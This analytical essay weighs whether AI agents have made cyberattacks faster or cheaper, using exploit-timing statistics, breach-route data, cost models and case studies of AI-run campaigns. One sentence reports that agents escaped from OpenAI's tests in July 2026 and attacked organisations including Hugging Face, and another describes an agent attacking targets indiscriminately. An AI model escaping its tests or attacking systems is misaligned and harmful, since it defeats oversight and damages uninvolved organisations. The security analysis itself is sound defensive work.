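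Mandiant, which Google owns, reports a steep fall in the mean time from the release of a fix to the first attack it knows of. According to the security company Duo, the mean was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 44 days in 2020 and early 2021, and 32 days in 2021 and 2022. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025, which means that, on average, the first known attack came before the fix.

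A negative time means that the attack came before the fix. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual summary of its investigations, interprets the mean of −7 as a sign that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a fix exists. Only these zero-day attacks can push the mean below zero, because someone who works backwards from a fix cannot attack before it comes out. The negative mean therefore doesn't show that attackers have become faster at turning fixes into exploits.

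The mean combines zero-days and n-days, so it can fall for different reasons. Of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 data, 97 (about 70%) were zero-days. The invented example below uses the same ratio.

| Ten exploited flaws (invented example) | Seven zero-days: first attack | Three n-days: first attack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 days before the fix | 40 days after the fix | +5 days |
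| Attackers use fixes immediately | 10 days before the fix | Same day as the fix | −7 days |
| Zero-day attacks start earlier, or fixes come later | 27 days before the fix | 40 days after the fix | about −7 days |

The second row shows what would happen if AI could turn fixes into exploits almost instantly. The third row has the same mean, even though nobody has become faster at using a fix. We can't tell from Mandiant's headline figure which of the two has happened.

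Most of the fall also came too early for AI agents to have caused it. The mean dropped by 70 days from 2018–19 to 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023. The first agent that could plan and run a whole search for vulnerabilities appeared in October 2024. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 to be the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

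Attackers can also speed up without AI. Many ransomware attacks involve two groups, one that breaks in and another that takes over. In 2022, the median time between the break-in and the handover was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in. This saves far more time than AI is usually claimed to save, and Mandiant attributes it to closer cooperation between criminals.

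### From two years to three hours

The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a chart that groups flaws by the year of their CVE record. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces a version in which the mean time to the first public exploit falls from 2.3 years for 2018 flaws to about three hours for 2026 flaws.

Much of this fall may come from the method. The data ends on 1 July 2026, so a flaw published that spring could appear in the chart only if someone had published an exploit within weeks. Suppose that half the exploits for each year's flaws appear immediately and the other half exactly two years later. The mean delay would seem to fall from one year for 2018 to zero for 2026, because the slower exploits for 2026 flaws would not appear until 2028.

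Lbath and colleagues reduce this problem by using only records that are at least 104 days old. They find that public exploit code now appears slightly later, a median of five days after the record in 2026 compared with one to two days from 2020 to 2025. Public exploit code is also an imperfect measure of attacks, because researchers publish a lot of code that no criminal uses and criminals rarely publish their own.

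### What changed in VulnCheck's catalogue

VulnCheck keeps a broader catalogue than CISA. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. These medians are far longer than those from CISA's catalogue because they include flaws that attackers first used years after publication.

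A fall of a third looks like good evidence of faster attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a longer edition of the same report, includes counts that show where the fall came from.

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
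| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share of newly exploited flaws that attackers used within a month of publication barely changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell mainly because a smaller share were more than a year old. CVE records grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, which gave attackers a larger number of recent flaws to choose from and could explain the smaller share of old ones.

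One row does show the growth we would expect if attackers were using AI to turn fixes into exploits. It covers flaws first attacked between one and 31 days after publication. VulnCheck counted 75 of these in six months of 2026, almost as many as the 80 it counted in all of 2025. A near-doubling of the rate is too large to be chance, though growth in disclosures probably explains part of it. Some flaws may also have moved down from the row above because software makers published them sooner, so attacks that would once have come before publication now come just after it.

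The share of vulnerabilities in this catalogue that attackers had used by the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to just under 29% in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), then fell to 23.4% in 2026. Vulnerabilities used that early are mostly zero-days, so the catalogue shows no sign that attackers have been using AI to find many more of them.

### Are attackers using more flaws?

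Attackers are exploiting slightly more flaws, but a much smaller share of all disclosed flaws. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. That count equalled 1.4% of the CVE records from the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

The security company Rapid7 counts only severe flaws, and its figures are less steady. Its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* counts 71 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers used in 2024 and 146 in 2025. The median time to a CISA listing fell from 8.5 days to five, which is some evidence that timing has not stayed flat. But in the second quarter of 2026, Rapid7 counted 40 exploited flaws, compared with 45 a year earlier, even though disclosures had doubled within a year. Rapid7 reports a 21% fall, but its counts give 11%. With counts this small, one quarter is weak evidence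 of a trend in either direction.

Some of the drop in the exploited share is temporary. More than 60% of the flaws in VulnCheck's 2026 figures had been public for over a month before the first known attack, and many of the flaws disclosed in 2026 have not yet been public long enough for such a late first attack.

Garrity also reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall share. Only one of the 126 CVE records from Anthropic's Project Glasswing was among Garrity's confirmed cases. Garrity concludes that frontier AI has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and that its effect is "real but modest".

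That conclusion is reasonable for flaws that others find with AI and attackers later use. But almost everyone who credits AI in a public record is a defender or a bounty hunter. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI doesn't report it, and when a victim discovers the attack, the record usually won't mention AI. The 1.3% is therefore very weak evidence of how often attackers themselves find flaws with AI.

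### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

Individual cases provide better evidence of how attackers use AI. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was the first to attract wide attention. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025), Anthropic believed the attackers worked for the Chinese state. They used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology, finance and chemical companies. Claude carried out the reconnaissance, exploit development and data theft with minimal human involvement. The figure of 30 counts every organisation targeted, including any where the attack failed. That is few for an agent that can work on many targets at once, and a well-staffed espionage group could have attacked as many by hand.

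The 2026 campaign against PaperCut, print-management software that many schools and offices use, was much larger. The security company GreyNoise found that one attacker had used AI agents to break into at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The attacker started with an empty workspace, made the first break-in in just under four hours, and gained administrator control of a victim's whole network two hours later. At one point the agents compromised 11 organisations within 26 seconds, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*.

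The four-hour figure is the most informative because it includes developing the exploit. It is also close to what Anthropic measured in its laboratory tests with published fixes. The flaw does not seem to have been new, since Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* dates the earliest work to 31 August, when a fixed version of PaperCut was already available for comparison. AI therefore appears to have made an n-day attack faster without finding a new flaw.

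The 26 seconds are less impressive, because an ordinary program can send a working exploit to thousands of servers. WannaCry spread around the world in 2017 without any language model. The agents might have helped more after the break-in, when each victim's network is different, but they were much less successful at taking over networks than at breaking into servers. According to SC Media, they gained full control at only 12 of the 395 organisations (3%), though at one it took as little as five minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network every time. That comparison is unfair to the agents, since they ran on a weaker DeepSeek model and the attacker may not have pursued every victim.

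The attacker also tried to avoid victims in 28 countries but sometimes failed. A person had evidently set limits for the agents but not checked every target.

The best figure for cost comes from a campaign against online shops. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 Gambit Security report whose title describes autonomous agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. They also use the report as part of their evidence that open-weight models can confirm vulnerabilities without human help. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues assumed for a professional penetration tester, $25 pays for 25 minutes of work, and few professionals could find and exploit a weakness in an unfamiliar shop in that time. But criminals have long attacked shops in bulk with simple scripts that cost almost nothing per target, so the agents clearly save money only if they could get into shops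 that scripts could not.

Some attackers may pay less than the official price of a model by stealing access to it. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three operations that the security company TrendAI analysed. One aimed partly to break into other people's AI services and get large amounts of cheap computing for running models.

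The three operations also differed a lot in how much people did.

| Operation | Period | Scale | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated platform | A short period in October 2026 | At least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan | 44 agents divided the work, from the search for targets to the reports |
| AI-assisted | 24 days in August and September 2026 | Several intrusions, one through a factory-set password | A person led, and AI sped up planning and tool-building |
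| Mostly manual | January to October 2026 | At least six campaigns | An experienced person attacked, and AI only helped write tools |

The second and third operations used passwords and published flaws. TrendAI concludes that AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". This closely matches the view that AI mainly makes known kinds of attack cheaper. TrendAI adds that attackers can now try thousands of doors at once, which is a large change for owners of systems that nobody used to try to break into.

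Other investigators report agents with even more freedom. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a case from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which an agent chose its own targets and attacked "indiscriminately". Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours' worth of target analysis in minutes. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google has seen state-backed groups and criminals adopt systems of several cooperating agents. According to the title, one such system turned flaws into working attacks by itself.

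The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026, which also used new flaws, attacked several organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

These cases are probably not typical of attackers who use AI. TrendAI studied servers that the attackers had left exposed, and investigators of the PaperCut campaign recovered the attacker's working files. Anthropic could observe the espionage campaign because the attackers used its model. A careful group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would leave much less evidence. Investigators may therefore be seeing the clumsier attackers, who are also the most likely to rely on old flaws and weak passwords.

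### Did defenders keep up?

AI may have helped defenders as much as attackers, which could explain the flat statistics. The best test so far is Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which studied 13 large American firms and organisations that received early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Mosk compared them with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, and separately with 26 large firms elsewhere that did not yet have it.

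The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix the flaws that outsiders reported. The share of their flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, mostly because of a drop in zero-days. Mosk calls this evidence suggestive rather than established, because only 13 firms had access.

The fall in the exploited share is less encouraging than it looks, because the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the 26 other firms. If a firm publishes two and a half times as many flaws and attackers use the same number as before, the share falls by 60%, which is close to the fall Mosk found. The extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers, which is good news, since attackers can learn of a flaw from each one. But if the firms had been removing flaws that attackers were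 about to use, the number exploited should have fallen. It might have stayed level because attackers were also finding more flaws, but the data cannot show whether they were.

Better defence also does not explain well why the time between a fix and the first attack has stayed flat. A maker that finds a flaw first can prevent a zero-day attack, but cannot slow down an attacker who studies the fix. Users who install the update quickly reduce the number of victims without delaying the first attack. Many organisations do not update quickly anyway. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

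### Do attackers need AI?

That 26% helps explain why attackers might not have used AI much. Someone who can break in through a two-year-old flaw has no reason to pay for a new exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon figures in which attackers exploited a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, used stolen credentials in 22% and used phishing in 16%. Mandiant, whose clients have different kinds of incident, puts exploits at about a third. In both datasets, most intrusions began without an exploit, and the exploits were often for known flaws. Google tracked only 90 zero-days in real attacks in 2025.

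The most capable models were also hard for criminals to get until recently. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and the first open-weight model to rival it, GLM-5.3, came out only in August 2026. Most of the statistics stop shortly before most of the documented campaigns began. Mandiant's figures end in 2025, VulnCheck's in June 2026 and Lbath and colleagues' timing figures in mid-July. The work on the PaperCut exploit began at the end of August, the more automated Japanese operations ran from August to October, and the PHP attacks came in October.

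This seems to be the best explanation for the lack of a trend up to mid-2026, but it is not a reason to expect that to continue.

### What the records miss

A change would be hard to detect in the records even if they were up to date. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) traced the dates of first exploitation for 3,756 flaws back to their sources. In 2,401 cases (64%), the date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and the attack came earlier by an unknown amount. Only 875 dates came from a first-hand observation, such as an attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine meant to attract attackers.

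Such delays matter a lot when the median is only two to five days. Suppose attackers used to need three days to build an exploit, AI reduces this to three hours, and CISA needs two days to confirm an attack. The measured time would fall from five days to just over two, and both figures are within the range of yearly medians that Lbath and colleagues found.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found errors large enough to create a false trend. In their first attempt, 40% of the attack dates were actually dates when exploit code was published, which a collection program had recorded as attacks. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws that attackers seemed to have used before disclosure from 458 to 86. One catalogue had also given 375 flaws listing dates that matched their publication times to the second. Accepting those dates would have raised the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure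 from 69 to 157.

The delays also vary with who makes the software. Mosk found that the first evidence of an attack on the Glasswing firms' software typically appeared on the day the flaw became public. For Chinese firms, whose exploited flaws are mostly in routers and cameras, the median delay was 175 days. CISA had listed 72% of the Glasswing firms' exploited flaws but only 6% of the Chinese firms'. If agents are now attacking cheap devices that few people monitor, as the Ptaceks expect, the evidence could take half a year to appear, or CISA might never list the flaws.

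An even bigger limitation is that these catalogues count flaws rather than victims. When an attacker uses one PaperCut flaw against 395 organisations, the catalogue gains at most one entry, and none if the flaw was already listed. A break-in through a factory-set password adds no entry. The time to exploit is similarly limited because it depends only on the first attacker, so it stays the same if AI lets 50 more groups use a flaw in its first week.

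If AI mainly makes known kinds of attack cheaper, more attackers should use familiar weaknesses against more victims. That would not add entries to the catalogues, so the flat number of new entries is only weak evidence against this view. It is better evidence against a large rise in zero-day attacks, at least up to the middle of 2026, because each new zero-day adds an entry once someone detects it. Investigators' records of break-ins would be a better place to look for the effect of cheaper attacks, but Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

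## If AI only makes old attacks cheaper, does the risk stay the same?

Many supporters of the cost view argue that if AI adds no new kind of attack, organisations don't need a new kind of defence. That can be good advice even if the risk grows, because organisations may only need to expand the defences they already have.

### Old attacks and old advice

Elze expects AI attacks to fade much as earlier kinds of attack did when the technology changed. Long before AI agents, criminals could rent exploit kits such as Blackhole, which attacked the browsers of people who visited a web page. Renters needed only a little money and a supply of visitors, and didn't have to know how to write an exploit. Other criminals stole card numbers in bulk from the tills of chains such as Target and Home Depot. The exploit kits faded when browsers dropped plug-ins such as Java and Flash, and the card thefts faded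 when chip cards and encryption left little useful data in the tills. Until something similar happens with AI, the advice is to update faster, expose fewer machines to the internet, tighten logins and divide networks so that one break-in doesn't spread.

Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, gives similar advice. In *Dichotomies*, Ellis (2026) expects no change in the fundamentals of defence, "only an increase in the tempo and the urgency of them". Attackers also exploit bad settings, misplaced passwords and too much trust between systems. Ellis considers these weaknesses more common than memory errors, easier to attack and harder to fix on a large scale. Ellis adds that finding a flaw and exploiting it take very different skills, so a surge in discoveries need not produce an equal surge in attacks.

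Exploit writers disagree. The researcher the Ptaceks admire most expects only variations on familiar techniques, while Seunghyun Lee already rates Mythos Preview as competent at browser research.

*Nowhere, man* (2026), from the security company Sophos, supports the familiar advice. It covers 661 cases up to October 2025, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Where investigators could identify the flaw, the attack came a median of 322 days after the maker's fix or warning, so faster exploits would have made little difference to most of these victims. Sophos confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a fake video. However, all these cases came before Mythos Preview, and investigators can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI.

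Neither Elze nor Ellis concludes that the risk stays the same. Elze thinks defenders have relied on attackers' inefficiency more than they like to admit, and Ellis calls the risk "real and accelerating". Elze's examples are a good reason to worry about old attacks becoming easier to carry out. Exploit kits mostly packaged techniques that skilled attackers could already use, and they were a serious problem until browser makers changed their products.

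### When does an attack pay?

A criminal who wants money has a reason to attack when

chance of success × gain from a success > cost of the attack.

In the following example, the targets are invented and one attack in ten is assumed to succeed. Attacking a target costs either $10,000 or $25, the price per target in the 2026 campaign against online shops.

| Invented example | Number of targets | Gain from a success | Average profit if an attack costs $10,000 | Average profit if an attack costs $25 |
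|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 10 | $5,000,000 | $490,000 | $499,975 |
| Medium-sized companies | 1,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $19,975 |
| Small businesses | 100,000 | $2,000 | −$9,800 | $175 |
| Households | 1,000,000 | $100 | −$9,990 | −$15 |

When an attack costs $10,000, only the 1,010 large and medium-sized companies are worth attacking. At $25, the small businesses are too, bringing the total to 101,010 targets. If criminals attack every worthwhile target once, the expected number of successful break-ins rises about a hundredfold, from 101 to 10,101, while the amount stolen less than doubles, from $25 million to $45 million. The exact ratios depend on the invented numbers, but the number of victims should grow faster than the losses wherever small targets are numerous and have little to steal.

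*Stop saying AI hacked the system* (Caruana, 2026) makes the same argument about small firms. Caruana thinks AI mainly makes known attacks cheaper, and compares it to a burglar who climbs in through an unlocked window instead of breaking down the door. But Caruana warns that small firms can no longer count on being too small to interest criminals, because attacks are now so cheap that a gain of a few hundred dollars makes one worthwhile.

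In the example, cheap attacks also put the larger companies in more danger, because agents remove most of the limit set by the number of skilled criminals. At $60 an hour, a $10,000 attack takes about 167 hours of skilled work, so attacking all 1,010 companies would take about 84 people working full time for a year. Without agents, many companies might escape because there are too few criminals with the skills to attack them all.

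Good security also deters fewer attackers when attacks are cheap. Suppose a medium-sized company improves its defences until only one attack in a hundred succeeds. The attacker's expected gain falls to $2,000, which is too little to justify spending $10,000 but is 80 times the cost of a $25 attack. The improvement is still worthwhile because it prevents nine break-ins out of ten. But to make a $25 attack unprofitable, the company would have to reduce the chance of success to less than one in 8,000.

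Scripts and exploit kits had already made many attacks very cheap, so AI may do little to lower the cost of attacks that work the same way everywhere. A large fall in cost is more plausible for attacks that used to require a person to study each victim's systems.

The example also leaves out the cost of turning a break-in into money. If it cost $1,800 to negotiate a $2,000 ransom and launder the payment, small businesses would not be worth attacking even at $25. AI might reduce those costs too.

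### Who can attack?

The example so far assumes that the same criminals attack more targets, but cheap expertise could also create new attackers. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron argue that an AI agent is useful to an attacker if it is better than a person in at least one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. They expect the most skilled people to keep an advantage for a while, but think ordinary criminals will gain a lot as rare expertise becomes something anyone can buy.

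This argument works even if AI mainly makes known attacks cheaper. An agent limited to published techniques still gives a beginner abilities that used to take years to learn. Elze would presumably reply that exploit kits did this too. But a kit contained a fixed set of exploits and stopped working when browsers changed, whereas an agent can try something else.

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

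Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. If AI mostly helped experts, we would expect a stronger relationship. This fits the idea that AI gives less-skilled people access to more dangerous work, though it does not show that their attacks succeeded.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the accounts are not a random sample of attackers. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Attackers who ran an open-weight model on their own computers do not appear in the data.

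The malware that people made with AI was mostly familiar. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which summarizes the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, compares AI-assisted malware with existing malware. In the median case, 55 known examples already did the same thing. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example. This supports the view that AI mainly makes known kinds of attack cheaper, but it is not independent of Anthropic's study, because Anthropic supplied some of its results to Verizon. Together, the two sources suggest that more people can now carry out serious attacks, mostly with techniques that defenders have seen before.

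First-time finders now receive most of the credits in vulnerability records. This is also a sign of wider access, although these finders report flaws instead of using them in attacks.

Less-skilled attackers may be easier to catch. Sophos points out that when they attack quickly and in large numbers, they make a lot of noise, which gives defenders a chance to notice them. That only helps if someone is watching, and missing logs were among the most common problems in Sophos's cases. In 29% of those cases, there were machines with no protection installed. The small organisations that become worth attacking when attacks get cheaper are probably also the least able to notice one.

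### Why use an exploit if a password works?

Pesoli and colleagues make a stronger argument against the idea that cheaper exploits will greatly increase the risk. Attackers want access, and they choose the cheapest reliable way to get it. To get into a company's software build system, an attacker can buy a stolen password, trick an employee or recruit an insider. If one of these costs less than an exploit, a drop in exploit prices may change nothing.

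How often attackers use each route depends on whose cases we count.

| Source | Exploited vulnerability | Stolen or misused credentials | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2025 report | 20% | 22% | 16% |
| Verizon, 2026 report | 31% | 13% | 16% |
| Mandiant, 2025 report | 33% | 16% | 14% by email |
| Mandiant, 2026 report | 32% | 9% | 6% by email, 11% by voice |
| Sophos, 2026 report | 16% | 42% | 6% |

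Pesoli and colleagues cite the 2025 figures. Kutscher gives most of Mandiant's newer figures, and SecurityWeek adds the 9% for stolen credentials. The Sophos figures are for the underlying cause of a break-in, not just the first step. Another 16% of Sophos's cases began with attackers guessing passwords. In total, Sophos attributes 67% of its cases to stolen passwords, phishing and other failures to control who can log in.

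In Verizon's data, exploits overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes this to slow updating, which fits the evidence better than AI does. The median time to fully repair a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to deal with. Verizon's press release for the study, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), comes close to crediting AI, which it says is cutting the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. But it also says that the data came before the latest models. In Mandiant's data, the share for exploits barely changed, so there may not have been a general shift towards exploits.

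Part of the fall in the share of breaches involving stolen credentials, from 22% to 13%, comes from a change in counting. Security Point Break (2026) explains that Verizon now counts pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to deceive someone, separately from credential abuse. Pretexting accounts for 6% of breaches. Adding all of it back would raise the share for credentials to 19%, which is still below exploits in first place, so the change could account for as much as two thirds of the fall.

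Mandiant's figures show that attackers switch routes. Email phishing fell from 14% to 6% as automatic filters improved, and voice phishing became the second most common way in. Cheaper exploits should therefore matter most where other routes are difficult, as in this invented example.

| Invented example | Getting in with a password | Writing an exploit before AI | Writing an exploit with AI | Cheapest route before AI | Cheapest route with AI |
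|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with weak logins | $100 | $10,000 | $500 | $100 | $100 |
| Company with strong logins | $20,000 | $10,000 | $500 | $10,000 | $500 |

AI cuts the cost of attacking the company with strong logins by 95%, but doesn't change the cost of attacking the one with weak logins. Strong logins still make the first company more expensive to attack, but it loses much of its advantage. If Pesoli and colleagues are right about how attackers choose, cheaper exploits will do the most damage to organisations that have already dealt with stolen passwords and phishing.

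AI can also make the other routes cheaper. Sophos says generative AI has removed the bad grammar that used to give phishing emails away, and lets unskilled people send convincing messages in bulk. The size of this effect is unclear because it is difficult to prove that a criminal used AI to write a particular email. But an agent that can attack thousands of small firms cheaply doesn't need an exploit for most of them. The choice between routes is a good reason to doubt that zero-days will dominate ordinary crime, but a much weaker reason to expect the total number of break-ins to stay the same.

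### Do vulnerabilities run out?

Defenders also use AI to find flaws. Whether this makes software much safer depends on how many flaws are left, because fixing a few hundred matters a lot if there are only a thousand and very little if there are a million. Security experts disagreed about this long before AI agents existed.

In 2014 people were debating whether the US National Security Agency should keep zero-days for its own use or get them fixed. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, explains that the benefit of fixing them depends on how common flaws are. If flaws are sparse, every fix helps, because it may remove one that another country or a criminal is relying on. If they are plentiful, two groups searching separately will mostly find different flaws, so fixing one group's finds hardly affects the other.

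Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others, so people often find the same ones. Two researchers independently found Heartbleed, a famous flaw in encryption software, within two days of each other, after everyone had missed it for two years. Schneier concluded that the government should disclose almost all the flaws it finds.

Dan Geer, another security expert, thought software flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all. It would offer ten times any competing bid and publish everything it bought. He proposed this in an August 2014 talk, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014), and the proposal also appears on the Dailydave mailing list. The plan makes sense if there are six flaws, since removing one leaves noticeably fewer, but not if there are six thousand. Project Glasswing is somewhat similar, except that a company pays for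 AI to find the flaws instead of a government buying them from people.

Both sides could be right about different software. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse in heavily studied programs such as Chrome and OpenSSL, but that the enormous amount of other code changes quickly and keeps gaining new flaws. By contrast, *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always has more flaws to find.

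### What earlier studies found

If flaws run out, people should find fewer of them over time in the same version of a program. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for such a decline in public records but could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. There was therefore no clear evidence that finding and fixing flaws had made software better.

Rescorla also questioned whether disclosing a flaw does more good than harm. A published fix tells attackers about the flaw while many machines still have it. If the finder stays silent, there is no damage unless someone else discovers the flaw. Let *r* be the chance that an attacker rediscovers it, *A* the damage from secret attacks before disclosure, and *B* the damage from attacks after disclosure. Disclosing is better when

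r × (A + B) > B.

If *A* and *B* are equal, *r* has to be more than 50% for disclosure to be better. The 40% rediscovery rate in BUSBY's records over 14 years would not be enough. But if AI raised *r* to 90%, disclosure would be better even if secret attacks did only an eighth as much damage as public ones. AI therefore strengthens the case for disclosure if it makes rediscovery more likely. But AI also increases *B*, because attackers can use it to turn a fix into an exploit before most people install the fix. If *B* becomes twice as large as *A*, the required chance of rediscovery rises from 50% to 67%.

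Unlike the earlier work, Ozment (2005) found some support, though inconclusive, for the idea that hunting for flaws is good for society. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Stuart Schechter, 2006) found that flaws in OpenBSD's older code were becoming rarer over the years.

OpenBSD is also where Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw. One old flaw does not contradict a general decline, but it shows why a falling rate of discovery can be misleading, since searchers may run out of flaws their methods can find while many others remain. Mozilla fixed flaws in Firefox at a low, steady rate in 2025, but many were clearly still there, because the rate jumped once agents were searching too.

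The high rate in April 2026 does not show that Firefox has an endless supply of flaws either. In the following example, searchers find the same share of the remaining flaws every month, and nobody adds new ones.

| Invented example | Flaws at the start | Share found each month | Found in month 1 | Found in month 12 | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 6 | 14 |
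| Plentiful | 100,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 290 | about 96,500 |

The two cases can be told apart only after the first month. Suppose an attacker secretly holds ten flaws, chosen at random. After a year, defenders would probably have fixed all ten in the sparse program, but at most one in the plentiful program. Faster discovery by defenders therefore helps a lot in the sparse case but makes little difference in the plentiful case, where an attacker with the same tools can easily find more flaws.

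In Rescorla's model, searchers choose flaws at random, so each remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. Real searches are not random, but the assumption was reasonable when researchers looked in different places with different methods. If attackers and defenders now use the same few AI models, they may find the same flaws in roughly the same order. Defenders could then remove most of the flaws attackers are about to find, even if the total number is enormous. They would have to search first and get the fixes installed in time, and an attacker with a better model or an unusual method could still find flaws they had missed.

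### Can defenders use their advantage?

In a post about Mythos Preview, Schneier judges that finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than fixing it and installing the fix, and he expects a more dangerous period in the short term. Many devices cannot receive updates, and the owners of many others don't install them. In Verizon's study, the share of known exploited flaws that organisations had fully repaired fell from 38% to 26% in a year. More discoveries could make this worse by giving the same staff more updates to install.

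Defenders do much better if they find a flaw before the software is released, because nobody has to install a fix and attackers never get a program with that flaw. Schneier, Adkins and Evron suggest that using AI to search for flaws could become a routine part of software development, with agents repairing them before each release. They also imagine organisations using agents to repair other companies' software without waiting for the maker, though they acknowledge it would be unclear whether such repairs were correct and who would be liable if they failed.

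Both ideas were speculative when they were published in October 2025. Mozilla and OpenAI have since shown that agents can find and help repair flaws on a large scale, which makes routine searches before release look realistic for well-funded software makers. Such searches would do little for the owner of an old router that its maker no longer supports, because attackers can also use AI to search the router's software for flaws, and nobody will issue a fix.
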